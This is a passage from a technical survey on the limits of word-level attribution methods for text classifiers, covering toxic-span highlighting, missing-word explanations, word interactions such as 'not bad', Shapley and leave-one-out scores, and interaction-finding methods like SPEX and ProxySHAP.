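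Some of the test posts are surely toxic by implication, and the organizers report that several teams found comments with no obvious toxic span. Nobody in these studies counted them, so although the competition shows that systems tend not to return an empty highlight, it gives no reliable estimate of how often an empty highlight is correct.

### Better spans, same limit

More recent work has made highlighted spans easier to read. *ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026) deals with Chinese, where common language models process one character at a time but most insults are phrases of several characters, so attribution scores highlight fragments. In the paper's example, the writer asks whether people elsewhere can be so crude too, and admits to feeling ashamed of being from Yunnan, a Chinese province. An ordinary classifier's highlight includes fragments translated as "o crude?" and "amed".

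ToxiTrace changes the classifier as well as the method for reading its scores. The researchers first train a classifier on whole comments and collect stretches of text with high gradient-based scores. They give these to a large language model, which corrects the boundaries. Then they train the classifier further, adding a penalty that pushes the gradients of toxic tokens above those of the other tokens:

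$$L = \frac{1}{|T|\,|N|}\sum_{i \in T}\sum_{j \in N}\max(0,\; g_j - g_i + m)$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the toxic phrases, $N$ is the set of all other tokens, $g_i$ is the length of the gradient at token $i$, and $m$ is a margin, set to 1. The penalty is zero when the gradient at every toxic token is longer than the gradient at every other token by at least 1. The full method raised the accuracy of a RoBERTa classifier on one Chinese dataset from 82.68% to 83.84%, so the more readable highlights did not reduce accuracy there.

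But the penalty needs toxic tokens, so if a comment is toxic and $T$ is empty, there is nothing to rank. The evaluation also uses 2,533 texts in which annotators had marked toxic phrases, so it does not test whether the system can return an empty highlight. Even in the Yunnan example, where the improved highlight marks the complete words for "crude", "person from Yunnan" and "ashamed", the reader still has to combine these words to understand the insult that people from Yunnan are crude.

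Training a classifier to produce approved gradients also carries some risk. Its highlights become more plausible, but the biography classifiers with manipulated attention weights showed that a classifier can learn to highlight the expected words while relying on others.

### When a label rests on a missing word

Implied toxicity is hard to study because people disagree about which posts have it. A missing word is easier to study because an experimenter can choose which word to leave out. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, did this with two first names.

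They wrote 10,000 different ten-word sentences and divided them into two classes, with "John" in every sentence of one class and "James" in its place in the other. They then trained the language model RoBERTa on this task 200 times, changing only the random seed, which affected the order of the sentences, the starting values of the final layer and the neurons switched off at each step. They picked 100 of the resulting models, all of which labelled every test sentence correctly.

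They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. At each layer, the method divides the score among the units that contributed to it, until every input token has a share. The calculation involves no randomness, so any differences between explanations of the same sentence must come from differences between the models.

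The researchers measured stability by comparing each model's explanation with the average explanation of the others. If $a^{(k)}$ is the list of word scores from model $k$ and there are $m$ models, then

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\operatorname{corr}\Bigl(a^{(k)},\ \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq k}a^{(j)}\Bigr)$$

A value of 1 means all the models give the same pattern of scores, and unrelated explanations give a value around 0. For the sentences with "John" and "James", stability was almost perfect. The name received a high score and the other nine words received scores near 0.

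The researchers then kept the sentences with "John" and replaced "James" in the other class with a random word, such as "today". A model could still learn to label every sentence correctly, but only the absence of "John" now distinguished the second class. In that class, stability fell to about 0.7. The average explanation was flatter, and the highest scores tended to fall on words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

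Someone who explains only one model would not see that training it again could highlight different words without changing the predictions. The remaining agreement of 0.7 seems to come largely from the position of words in the sentence, so it is weak evidence that the highlighted words have anything to do with the label.

The experiment has a weakness, which Loncour and colleagues partly acknowledge. Replacing a name with a random word can make the sentence incoherent, and a model might learn to notice the odd word. The class would then have a visible marker after all, which could explain some of the relevance around the replaced word. Deleting the name instead would not have solved the problem, because the sentences without "John" would have been one word shorter and the model could have used their length.

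The researchers also found that stability differed between the two classes in a real task, sorting French press articles into information and opinion. This fits the idea that one class has clearer markers than the other, but real articles differ in many other ways, which could also explain the result.

### Searching for what could be added

If a label depends on something missing from the input, adding things until the label changes can reveal what is missing. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call this a pertinent negative, a factor whose absence is necessary for the classification. The term comes from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but if the patient has no chills and is not coughing up sputum, the doctor will probably diagnose flu. The chills and sputum are pertinent negatives, while the cough,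 cold and fever are pertinent positives, factors whose presence is enough to support the diagnosis.

A pertinent negative is a feature whose absence supports the label, as the absence of chills supports a diagnosis of flu. It differs from a word with a negative attribution score, such as "revelatory" in a hostile film review, which is present in the text and counts against the label.

To find pertinent negatives for an input $x$ with label $t$, the method searches for a small addition $\delta$ that makes a different label win:

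$$\min_{\delta}\; c\cdot\max\Bigl\{f_t(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq t}f_i(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Bigr\}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term shrinks as another label overtakes $t$, and stops shrinking once the lead reaches $\kappa$. The next two terms keep the addition small. The last term uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic inputs, to penalize additions that make the input look unnatural. For a handwritten 3, the method found that adding a short horizontal line at the top would turn the digit into a 5. The explanation for "3" is then that certain strokes are present and this line is absent.

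The method suits handwritten digits because a black background means that nothing is there, and the search can draw on it. Text has no such background. A ten-word sentence has eleven places to insert a word, so a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 330,000 single insertions, most of them ungrammatical. The smallest insertion that changes the classification may also be unhelpful. In "The waiter was friendly and the parking was easy", a reader notices that the food goes unmentioned, but a classifier might switch to "positive" if "superb" were inserted before "parking". That would show that the classifier is sensitive to the word "superb", but not that the missing food affected its original classification.

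### Scoring the same label on other texts

Hesse and colleagues avoid this search by looking at inputs where the missing concept is already present, as in the example of the spaniel's snout. A classifier's output, like a neuron inside it, can encode the absence of a concept with only two connections. One carries a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and the other supplies positive activation from something else. The output is then high when that other thing is present and the concept is absent.

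Ordinary attribution misses the absence of a word. For example, suppose a classifier gives the label "no John" a score of 2 if the name is missing and −2 if it is present.

| Text | Word deleted | Score for "no John" before | Score after | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone painted the fence | any word | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| John painted the fence | John | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| John painted the fence | any other word | −2 | −2 | 0 |

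For the sentence about "someone", all the scores are zero. That is accurate, because no word in the sentence affects the label, but it tells the reader nothing. Shapley values would be zero as well if absence meant deletion. The useful number appears only when one scores the label "no John" on a sentence to which the classifier gives the other label. Hesse and colleagues call this non-target attribution. For a text classifier, the procedure would be as follows:

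1. Choose the label to explain, such as "no John".
2. Collect texts to which the classifier gives other labels.
3. Compute word scores on those texts for the chosen label, even though the classifier did not predict it.
4. Look for words with strongly negative scores. Their presence counts against the chosen label, so their absence may support it.
5. Insert such a word into texts that do have the chosen label, and check that the score falls.

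The last step matters because attribution scores are noisy, and Hesse and colleagues warn that a negative score alone does not guarantee an encoded absence. The step also tests whether a general pattern applies to a particular text. If adding "John" to the sentence about the fence lowers its score for "no John", the absence of the name mattered for that sentence.

When there are two labels, many classifiers compute a single score and use its sign to choose between them. Non-target attribution then gives the same numbers as an ordinary explanation of the other class, with the signs reversed, and its benefit is in knowing which texts to examine. With many labels, the method can be more informative because it shows which features of each competing class count against the label being explained.

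### Evidence from images

So far, the evidence that classifiers encode absences comes from image classifiers. Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to decide whether a picture contained a green pixel. Every picture also contained between 8 and 12 pixels of other colours. For the label "no green pixel" on a picture without green, integrated gradients highlighted red and blue pixels. Those pixels raised the score, but they occurred in both classes and so could not distinguish them. When Hesse and colleagues applied the method to the same label on a picture with a green pixel, that pixel received a negative score.

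They then tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. In the network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the unit least. Since random patches had little effect, the fall to 0.94 was not simply a reaction to a damaged picture. Some units that responded to one breed of dog were suppressed by features of a similar breed.

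An experiment with pictures of skin lesions shows how a correction can fail when developers overlook absences. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures in which every benign lesion, but no malignant one, appeared next to a colourful patch, and the classifier came to rely on the patch. The usual correction penalizes attributing the output "benign" to the patch in pictures of benign lesions. This raised accuracy on pictures without patches from 51% to 77%. But when the researchers put patches next to the malignant lesions, the classifier recognized only 17% of them. It had apparently stopped treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but still treated a missing patch as a sign of a malignant one.

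The researchers then also penalized attribution of the "malignant" score to the patch on the benign pictures. Accuracy without patches reached 81%, matching a classifier trained on unbiased data, and the classifier recognized 43% of the malignant lesions next to patches, up from 17%. It still missed more than half of these lesions, so Hesse and colleagues are too generous in describing the bias as successfully removed. But the improvement suggests that the missing patch had been part of the problem.

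A text classifier could have a similar bias. If every harmless comment in the training data came with a polite greeting, the classifier might treat a missing greeting as a sign of toxicity. Non-target attribution should be able to detect this, but Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work. Inserting words also has more side effects than pasting patches, since a new word can change a sentence's grammar and the meaning of nearby words.

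### Why the insertion test does not extend to implied meaning

Neither a missing word nor an implied meaning can be highlighted, because neither is written in the text, but a missing word can be tested by inserting it. If a classifier depends on the absence of "John", inserting "John" changes the score, and the change can be attributed to that word. The sentence "I checked my watch twice before the titles had finished" implies boredom without any particular word being missing. Inserting "boring" would probably raise the score for "negative", but only because "boring" is itself a negative word, so the increase would not show whether the classifier had already inferred boredom from the rest of the sentence.

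One could instead try to cancel the implication, for example by adding "because my train left at ten". A lower score for "negative" would then be some evidence that the classifier had responded to the implied boredom, but it might also have reacted to the word "train" or to the longer sentence. Many other additions would also cancel the implication, such as a remark about a new watch or a babysitter who had to leave, and none of them states that boredom was implied. A written explanation can state this, but a highlight can only mark words that are already in the text.

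## Why can one score per word not express dependence on other words?

In "The hotel was not bad", every word that matters is in the text, so a highlight can mark them all. But the highlight gives each word a single number, which can't show that the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" comes before it.

### Two ways to score "not bad"

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these scores, where positive numbers mean praise (the numbers are invented).

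| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "bad" | −1 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

With two words, the Shapley value averages two comparisons: adding the word to an empty text and adding it to the other word.

$$a_{\text{not}} = \tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-(-1)\bigr)=1 \qquad a_{\text{bad}} = \tfrac12(-1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0$$

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 2, because deleting it lowers the classifier's score from 1 to −1. It gives "bad" a score of 1, because deleting it lowers the classifier's score from 1 to 0.

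Someone who reads the Shapley values will probably conclude that "bad" has no effect on the classifier's score and that "not" counts as praise. Both conclusions are wrong, because deleting "bad" changes the score and "not" alone scores 0. The leave-one-out scores suggest that "bad" counts as praise, although "bad" alone scores −1. The leave-one-out scores also add up to 3, while the whole phrase scores 1.

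The methods differ in how they treat the interaction. The separate effects of the two words, $u = 0$ and $v = -1$, add up to −1, but the phrase scores +1, so the interaction $w$ is 2. In terms of $u$, $v$ and $w$, the scores are as follows.

| Method | Score of one word | Score of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $u + w/2$ | $v + w/2$ |
| Leave-one-out | $u + w$ | $v + w$ |

The Shapley value splits the interaction between two words evenly, and leave-one-out adds all of it to each word's score. Either way, the reader cannot tell how much of a word's score comes from the word itself.

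No other pair of scores would solve the problem. Suppose "not" gets $a$ and "bad" gets $b$. Adding these scores gives predictions of $a$ for "not", $b$ for "bad" and $a+b$ for "not bad". The errors are the absolute values of $a$, $b+1$ and $1-a-b$. These three expressions sum to 2 whatever $a$ and $b$ are, so the total error is at least 2. The Shapley values reach that minimum, while the leave-one-out scores give a total error of 6.

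### Different classifiers with the same highlight

Different classifiers can have the same highlight, because a highlight contains two numbers and the classifier's behaviour involves three ($u$, $v$ and $w$). Suppose a company uses a classifier to identify complaints among its emails, and one email contains "refund" and "refused". Here are three possible classifiers.

| | Fires only if both words are present | Adds a half for each word | Fires if either word is present |
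|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with one word | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Score with both words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Leave-one-out scores | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

All three classifiers have the same Shapley values, but they score "The refund arrived within a day" differently. The classifier that needs both words gives it 0, the one that adds ½ for each word gives it ½, and the one that needs either word gives it 1. A developer therefore cannot tell from the highlight whether thank-you emails about refunds will be classified as complaints. An interaction score for the pair would distinguish the three classifiers.

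*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves the either-word result with AI models in place of words. Two models with identical responses each receive half the credit, even though either would be enough alone. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives a similar result for a function that multiplies its features. If the expected product is zero whenever a feature is missing, each of $d$ features receives $1/d$ of the output, whatever its value. With inputs of 4 and 0.5, the product is 2 and each input gets 1.

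Ten words have 1,024 subsets, and the classifier can give each subset a different score, but an explanation with one score per word contains only ten numbers. This mismatch grows with the length of the text.

### When either word is enough

Leave-one-out does distinguish the three complaint classifiers, but when either of two words would be enough for the label, it gives both a score of zero, the same as a word that never affects the classifier. In "a dreadful, terrible film", it could leave both adjectives unmarked, although they are the whole reason for the label.

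Real classifiers often behave like this to some degree, because the sigmoid function flattens near 0 and 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an example with two cues that support the same label. Removing one lowers the log odds (the score before the sigmoid) from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943, so leave-one-out on probabilities gives the cue a score of 0.046.

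Explaining the log odds instead of the probability partly corrects this. But when Delaunay tested the correction on planted rules, it made the explanations better at showing that either word was enough and worse at showing that both were necessary.

In *Interpreting Text Classifiers by Learning Context-sensitive Influence of Words*, Kumar, Dixit and Shah (2021) provide some evidence that one word rarely decides a label. They masked each word of a film-review sentence in turn and checked whether the predicted label changed. Across four classifiers, 73% to 82% of sentences kept their label whichever word was masked. The score may still have fallen considerably in some cases, so these figures do not measure redundancy directly.

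### Replacing a word with likely alternatives

Input marginalization, a method from 2020, tries to improve on leave-one-out by keeping the sentence natural. It uses the language model BERT to guess words that could fill the gap, and then averages the classifier's output over the guesses. If $f$ is now the probability of the label, $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, and $x_{i \to w}$ is the text with $w$ in its place, the change in probability is

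$$f(x)-\sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\,f(x_{i \to w})$$

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found a flaw in this idea. One of BERT's guesses is usually the original word, and putting that word back changes nothing. Only the other guesses contribute:

$$\sum_{w \neq x_i} p(w \mid x_{-i})\,\bigl[f(x)-f(x_{i \to w})\bigr]$$

If BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.81, the probabilities of its other guesses total 0.19. The average output can then differ from the original output by at most 0.19, however much the classifier relies on the word. The final score can exceed 0.19 because the method converts both outputs to log odds before subtracting, which can enlarge a small difference when the classifier is almost certain.

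One of the paper's examples pairs "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" with "A group of people prepare cars for racing". The correct label is "contradiction", and the balloons are an important reason for it. But BERT can easily predict any one of the words "hot air balloons" from the other two. It gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, "air" 0.988 and "balloons" 0.963, so the words get scores near zero. The scores stayed near zero all three times the researchers gave the classifier's last layer random weights, so we can learn little about this classifier from them.

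Pham and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers for film reviews, sentence pairs and reading comprehension, with texts averaging about 20, 24 and 299 tokens respectively. BERT predicted the missing token exactly in 49%, 59% and 65% of cases, and assigned these correct predictions an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86. It also exactly predicted 41%, 43% and 69% of the tokens that people had marked as important.

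The researchers compared input marginalization with plain leave-one-out on six measures and found no convincing evidence that input marginalization was better. It had a clear advantage on only one measure, which favoured it by also filling gaps with BERT's guesses. On the reading passages, it recovered 6% of the tokens that people had highlighted, compared with 29% for leave-one-out.

Natural replacements did help LIME, which removes about half the words at a time. The researchers deleted the top-scoring 10% of words from film reviews and retrained the classifier on what remained. Its accuracy was 75.5% with ordinary LIME scores and 74.0% when BERT had filled the gaps left by LIME. Lower accuracy is better because it means the deleted words carried more information. This small improvement suggests that the problem with input marginalization comes from replacing one word while the words around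 it stay in place. Pham and colleagues suggest using input marginalization on phrases instead.

### How far the argument generalizes

The calculation for "not bad" extends to longer texts. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) considers functions that add up products of features, where each product is 1 only if all its features are present. For every subset of features, it compares the sum of the scores with the true output, then adds up the errors. The paper proves a lower bound on this total error, and its numerical results show the bound growing roughly exponentially with the number of features. Giving one score to each product instead of each feature removes the error.

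The total error grows exponentially, but the number of subsets grows even faster, so the average error per subset shrinks. In the paper's main example, which has nine features, giving every feature a score of zero produces a total error of 16 over 512 subsets. But all of that error falls on subsets with at least six features, including the full text, and these are the texts a reader is most likely to care about.

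That result depends on the function being explained. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that the design of transformers, the networks behind BERT and the GPT models, creates a more general problem. An additive model gives each token a weight and adds the weights up:

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i)$$

The proof uses a text that repeats one token $k$ times. In a transformer, attention computes a weighted average of vectors that represent the tokens. The tokens are identical, so each gets an attention weight of $1/k$, and the average and the output stay the same however long the text is. In an additive model, each repetition adds the token's weight to the output, so a transformer cannot be equivalent to an additive model unless its output is constant or depends only on the first token. The proof also covers transformers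 with several layers.

The proof assumes that the network has no information about token positions and that the text has no start marker. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) supports the result under similar conditions. If a transformer has no position information and every token can attend to every other, it gives "10" and "1100" the same representation, because both contain the digits in the same proportions. But BERT has position information and normally a start marker. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) shows that attention can count repeated tokens when there is a start marker, because the marker's share of the attention shrinks with each repetition.

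Leemann and colleagues reply that a network of realistic size could not recover the sums from these averages, because there are far too many possible texts. This reply is weaker than the proof, because a network does not have to memorize every text if a simple formula can turn the marker's share of attention into a count.

The researchers also tested unmodified BERT and GPT-2 models. The training texts were random sequences drawn from ten words, and the labels depended on the sum of fixed word weights. When given sequences containing only "perfect", which had a weight of 1.5, the models produced almost constant output whatever the sequence length. SHAP overestimated the word's weight in short sequences and underestimated it in long ones. Such sequences would have been very rare in training, so the test partly measures how the models handle unusual texts. Still, a simpler network without attention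 came close to the correct weight.

Even if a transformer is never exactly additive, an additive explanation could still be a good approximation near one particular text, which is all that LIME is designed to provide. Delaunay tested this on the two-sentence task with the balloons by measuring how well word scores predicted a classifier's output on shortened copies of the text. The median $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.028 for probabilities and 0.333 for log odds. Both values are low, but they don't show which scale is better because they describe different quantities. The task probably makes additive scores look worse than they would elsewhere, since its label depends on how two sentences relate.

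Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token two scores, a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. When the researchers removed up to ten tokens from a text, explanations using both value and importance scores predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method.

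But the formula cannot express how "not" reverses "bad" in "not bad". The weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and sum to 1, so the output is always a weighted average of the tokens' values. If "not" alone scores 0 and "bad" alone scores −1, the phrase must score between −1 and 0 and cannot reach +1. The paper acknowledges that its scores do not cover the meaning of phrases.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

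In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether we can infer from the scores how a model would respond if one feature changed. They consider methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

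For such methods, the researchers prove that any score for a feature is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the input. In the worst case, someone trying to tell from the score whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output can do no better than guess. SHAP satisfies the requirements in the theorem, but the theorem limits how its scores can be used. Sarpong and Commey are therefore not quite right to describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

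The proof assumes that the feature can take a range of values, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the possible models include simple piecewise-linear functions. Neural networks meet the last condition. In the experiments, which used tables and images, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing.

The theorem does not apply directly to highlights based on deleting words, because each word is then either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues can construct their counterexamples with a single feature. With deletion, a complete score for the only word in a text would equal the effect of deleting it, so the ambiguity comes from other words, as in the refund example.

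Other theorems concern agreement between models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) assumes that two features carry nearly the same information and that equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one model to the next, unless it leaves the two features unranked. This matters to someone who wants one ranking to hold after retraining, but it does not rule out a faithful ranking for a single classifier.

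*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proves that different types of model can persistently disagree about which features matter, even if all are accurate. The proof assumes that the true relationship between features and labels contains at least one interaction. The paper studies tabular data and does not establish how much disagreement a weak interaction would cause.

Interactions also make reliable rationales harder to find. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and Katz, 2026) studies the search for a minimal set of features that provably guarantees a network's prediction. This search is easier for networks that add up a separate function of each feature. With interactions, even among a small fixed number of features, it can take exponential time in the worst case, though the paper gives faster algorithms for some restricted kinds of network.

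### What one score per word can tell us

The scores for "not bad" are still correct. As *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains, a Shapley value is the expected contribution of a player who joins the others in random order. "Bad" lowers the score by 1 if it joins before "not" and raises it by 1 if it joins afterwards, so its average contribution is 0. The leave-one-out result is also correct, because deleting "bad" from this phrase would lower the score by 1. But we can't tell from either number whether the classifier treats "bad" as praise.

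The same work proves a uniqueness result like Lundberg and Lee's. One of its conditions is that when two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game must equal the sum of its shares in the two games. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) corrects details in Lundberg and Lee's arguments. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* objects that the condition about adding games suits additive models, and that the values are hard to interpret for other models. Uniqueness shows that the division is principled, but the division may still leave some questions about the classifier unanswered.

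When a classifier adds up independent word weights, the interactions between words are zero. Leave-one-out and Shapley values then agree, and their sums correctly predict the score of every shortened text. Many sentiment and toxicity datasets come reasonably close to this case, which helps explain why a list of 119 words did so well at marking toxic spans.

Pham and colleagues found similar evidence in film reviews. When they deleted the 10% of words with the highest leave-one-out scores and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6%. Deleting a random 10% of words lowered it only to 89.2%. The high-scoring words therefore carried much of the sentiment, even though the scores did not account for interactions.

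Scores can also rank words well even when their exact values are unreliable. In a test by Leemann and colleagues that used only the ranking, SHAP performed about as well as the two-score method.

A developer can check whether two highlighted words act independently by deleting both at once. If the drop in score differs from the sum of their leave-one-out scores, the words interact. For "not bad", the leave-one-out scores add up to 3, but deleting both words lowers the score by 1.

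## Do scores for groups of words solve the problem?

An explanation can give the pair "not bad" a score of its own. The usual choice is the interaction, which combines four of the classifier's scores:

$$\text{interaction} = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first}) - f(\text{second}) + f(\text{neither})$$

With the invented scores for "not bad", the interaction is $1 - 0 - (-1) + 0 = 2$. The explanation is then 0 for "not", −1 for "bad" and 2 for the pair. These numbers add up to the phrase's score of 1, and they also give the right score when either word is missing. For the three complaint classifiers with identical Shapley values, the interaction of "refund" and "refused" is 1 if the classifier needs both words, 0 if each word adds a half, and −1 if either word is enough.

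### Pairs in a longer text

In a longer text, the interaction of two words can depend on which other words are present. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, average over the possibilities. They put the words in a random order, keep only the words that come before both members of the pair, and calculate the interaction there. The average over all orders is

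$$I_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{f(T\cup\{i,j\}) - f(T\cup\{i\}) - f(T\cup\{j\}) + f(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

where $T$ is a set of other words and $|T|$ is its size. A single word gets the score it would have in an otherwise empty text, and all the scores together add up to the score of the whole text minus that of the empty one. The method also works for larger groups, up to a size that the user chooses. If the limit is two and the classifier relies on a combination of three words, the index divides that effect equally among the three pairs, so the reader sees three pairs where the classifier uses one triple.

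The researchers applied the index to a film-review classifier and reported each interaction as a fraction of the total change in score. The negation in "won't be disappointed" accounted for 0.778. A less obvious interaction, between "crisp" and the "A" that opens the review "A crisp psychological drama", accounted for 0.48. Computing exact values requires evaluating every subset of the words, so the researchers first used integrated gradients to select a few influential words and looked for interactions only among those. They suggest Shapley values as another way to select the words, but that could fail for "not bad", where "bad" has a Shapley value of 0 and might not be selected.

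Interaction methods can disagree with each other, just as methods for single words do. Suppose a classifier outputs 1, meaning a complaint, when at least two of the words "refund", "refused" and "angry" are present, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair of words a score of ⅓. The older Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0, because the pair's interaction is 1 without the third word and −1 with it, and this index weights the two cases equally.

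Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend integrated gradients in a similar way. The score that integrated gradients gives to input $i$ is itself a function of all the inputs, so one can apply integrated gradients to that score and find out how much input $j$ contributed to it. For inputs that are single numbers, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

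The method is called integrated Hessians, after the table of second derivatives it uses. A second derivative measures how the effect of one input changes with another. Many networks consist of straight-line pieces, whose second derivatives are zero, so the researchers smooth the network slightly before the calculation. The method scores pairs of words but not larger groups.

One paper compares two sentiment classifiers by scoring the interactions between pairs of words in "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, labelled the sentence positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network labelled it negative with 97.6% confidence and showed mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The pair scores suggest why only one classifier got the sentence right. This is only one example, and the paper's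 systematic comparison with other methods used simulated data instead of text.

### How SPEX finds the important groups

A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets. A 100-word review contains 4,950 pairs and about 79 million groups of up to five words, so no method can test them all. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing every group by assuming that only a few groups, all of them small, have a large effect.

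SPEX writes the classifier's score as a sum with one term for each group $T$:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of words present and $F(T)$ is the group's coefficient. Adding or removing one word of a group reverses the sign of that group's term. For "not bad", the coefficients are −½ for "not", 0 for "bad" and ½ for the pair, which is a quarter of the interaction. SPEX looks for the large coefficients as follows:

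1. It masks different selections of words in thousands of copies of the text and records the classifier's score for each copy. The selections follow a pattern that sorts all possible groups into 256 bins and reveals the sum of the coefficients in each bin. SPEX does this with three different sortings. Because few coefficients are large, many bins should contain only one of them.
2. It finds out which group a large coefficient belongs to. If SPEX reverses the masking of one word in every copy, the bin's sum changes sign when the group contains that word. Testing the words one at a time would take too long, so SPEX reverses several at once and decodes the resulting signs with an error-correcting code, a technique for repairing garbled messages. The small coefficients in the bin play the part of the noise.
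3. It subtracts the coefficient from every bin to which it contributed. This can leave another bin with a single large coefficient, so SPEX repeats the search until it finds no more.

With these settings, a text of 12 to 36 words requires 21,504 runs of the classifier, and a text of about 1,000 to 2,000 words requires 43,008. The number of runs therefore grows slowly with length, but it is high even for a short review. SPEX also assumes that only a few groups matter, so it can fail when many do.

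### What the tests found

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews classified by DistilBERT and on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For HotpotQA, they treated each sentence as a unit and measured how likely a Llama model was to repeat its original answer. For each text, they checked how well an explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 randomly masked copies. The table gives the average $R^2$ (1 is perfect). The middle column shows results for a method that fits a score to every unit and every pair, which is feasible only for short texts.

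| Text | SPEX | All pairs | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | – | 0.59 |
| Questions, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Questions, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Questions, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | – | 0.53 |

Group scores clearly improve on LIME, especially for the shorter question texts. But the comparison somewhat disadvantages LIME, because random masking removes about half of the text and LIME is designed to be accurate close to the original. SPEX's main advantage over other interaction methods is that it can handle long texts. On questions with 16 to 31 sentences, a method that also tried every group of three scored 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX.

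In "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods credited both "never" and "fails" for the positive label, while SPEX identified them as an interacting pair. In one 128-sentence HotpotQA text, the most important group of three was exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

### Cheaper approximations

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses another pattern to reduce the number of model runs. When a group is important, the smaller groups inside it usually are too. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one member of an important group left a group that was also important more than 80% of the time on average.

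Decision trees suit this pattern because they check one condition at a time, such as whether "never" is present and then whether "fails" is. ProxySPEX trains a collection of trees to predict the classifier's scores on masked texts, then extracts the interactions from them. It matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the model runs, and on film reviews it was about three times faster overall.

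The trees are only a stand-in for the classifier, so their interactions can differ from the classifier's own. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this with a method called ProxySHAP. If $g$ is the collection of trees and $I$ is an interaction score, then

$$I(f) = I(g) + I(f-g)$$

ProxySHAP calculates the first term exactly and can estimate the second from the same masked inputs. The exact calculation stays fast for deep trees, while ProxySPEX's running time can grow exponentially with tree depth. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and a leading regression method, often by orders of magnitude. The datasets include language tasks, but 32 are tabular.

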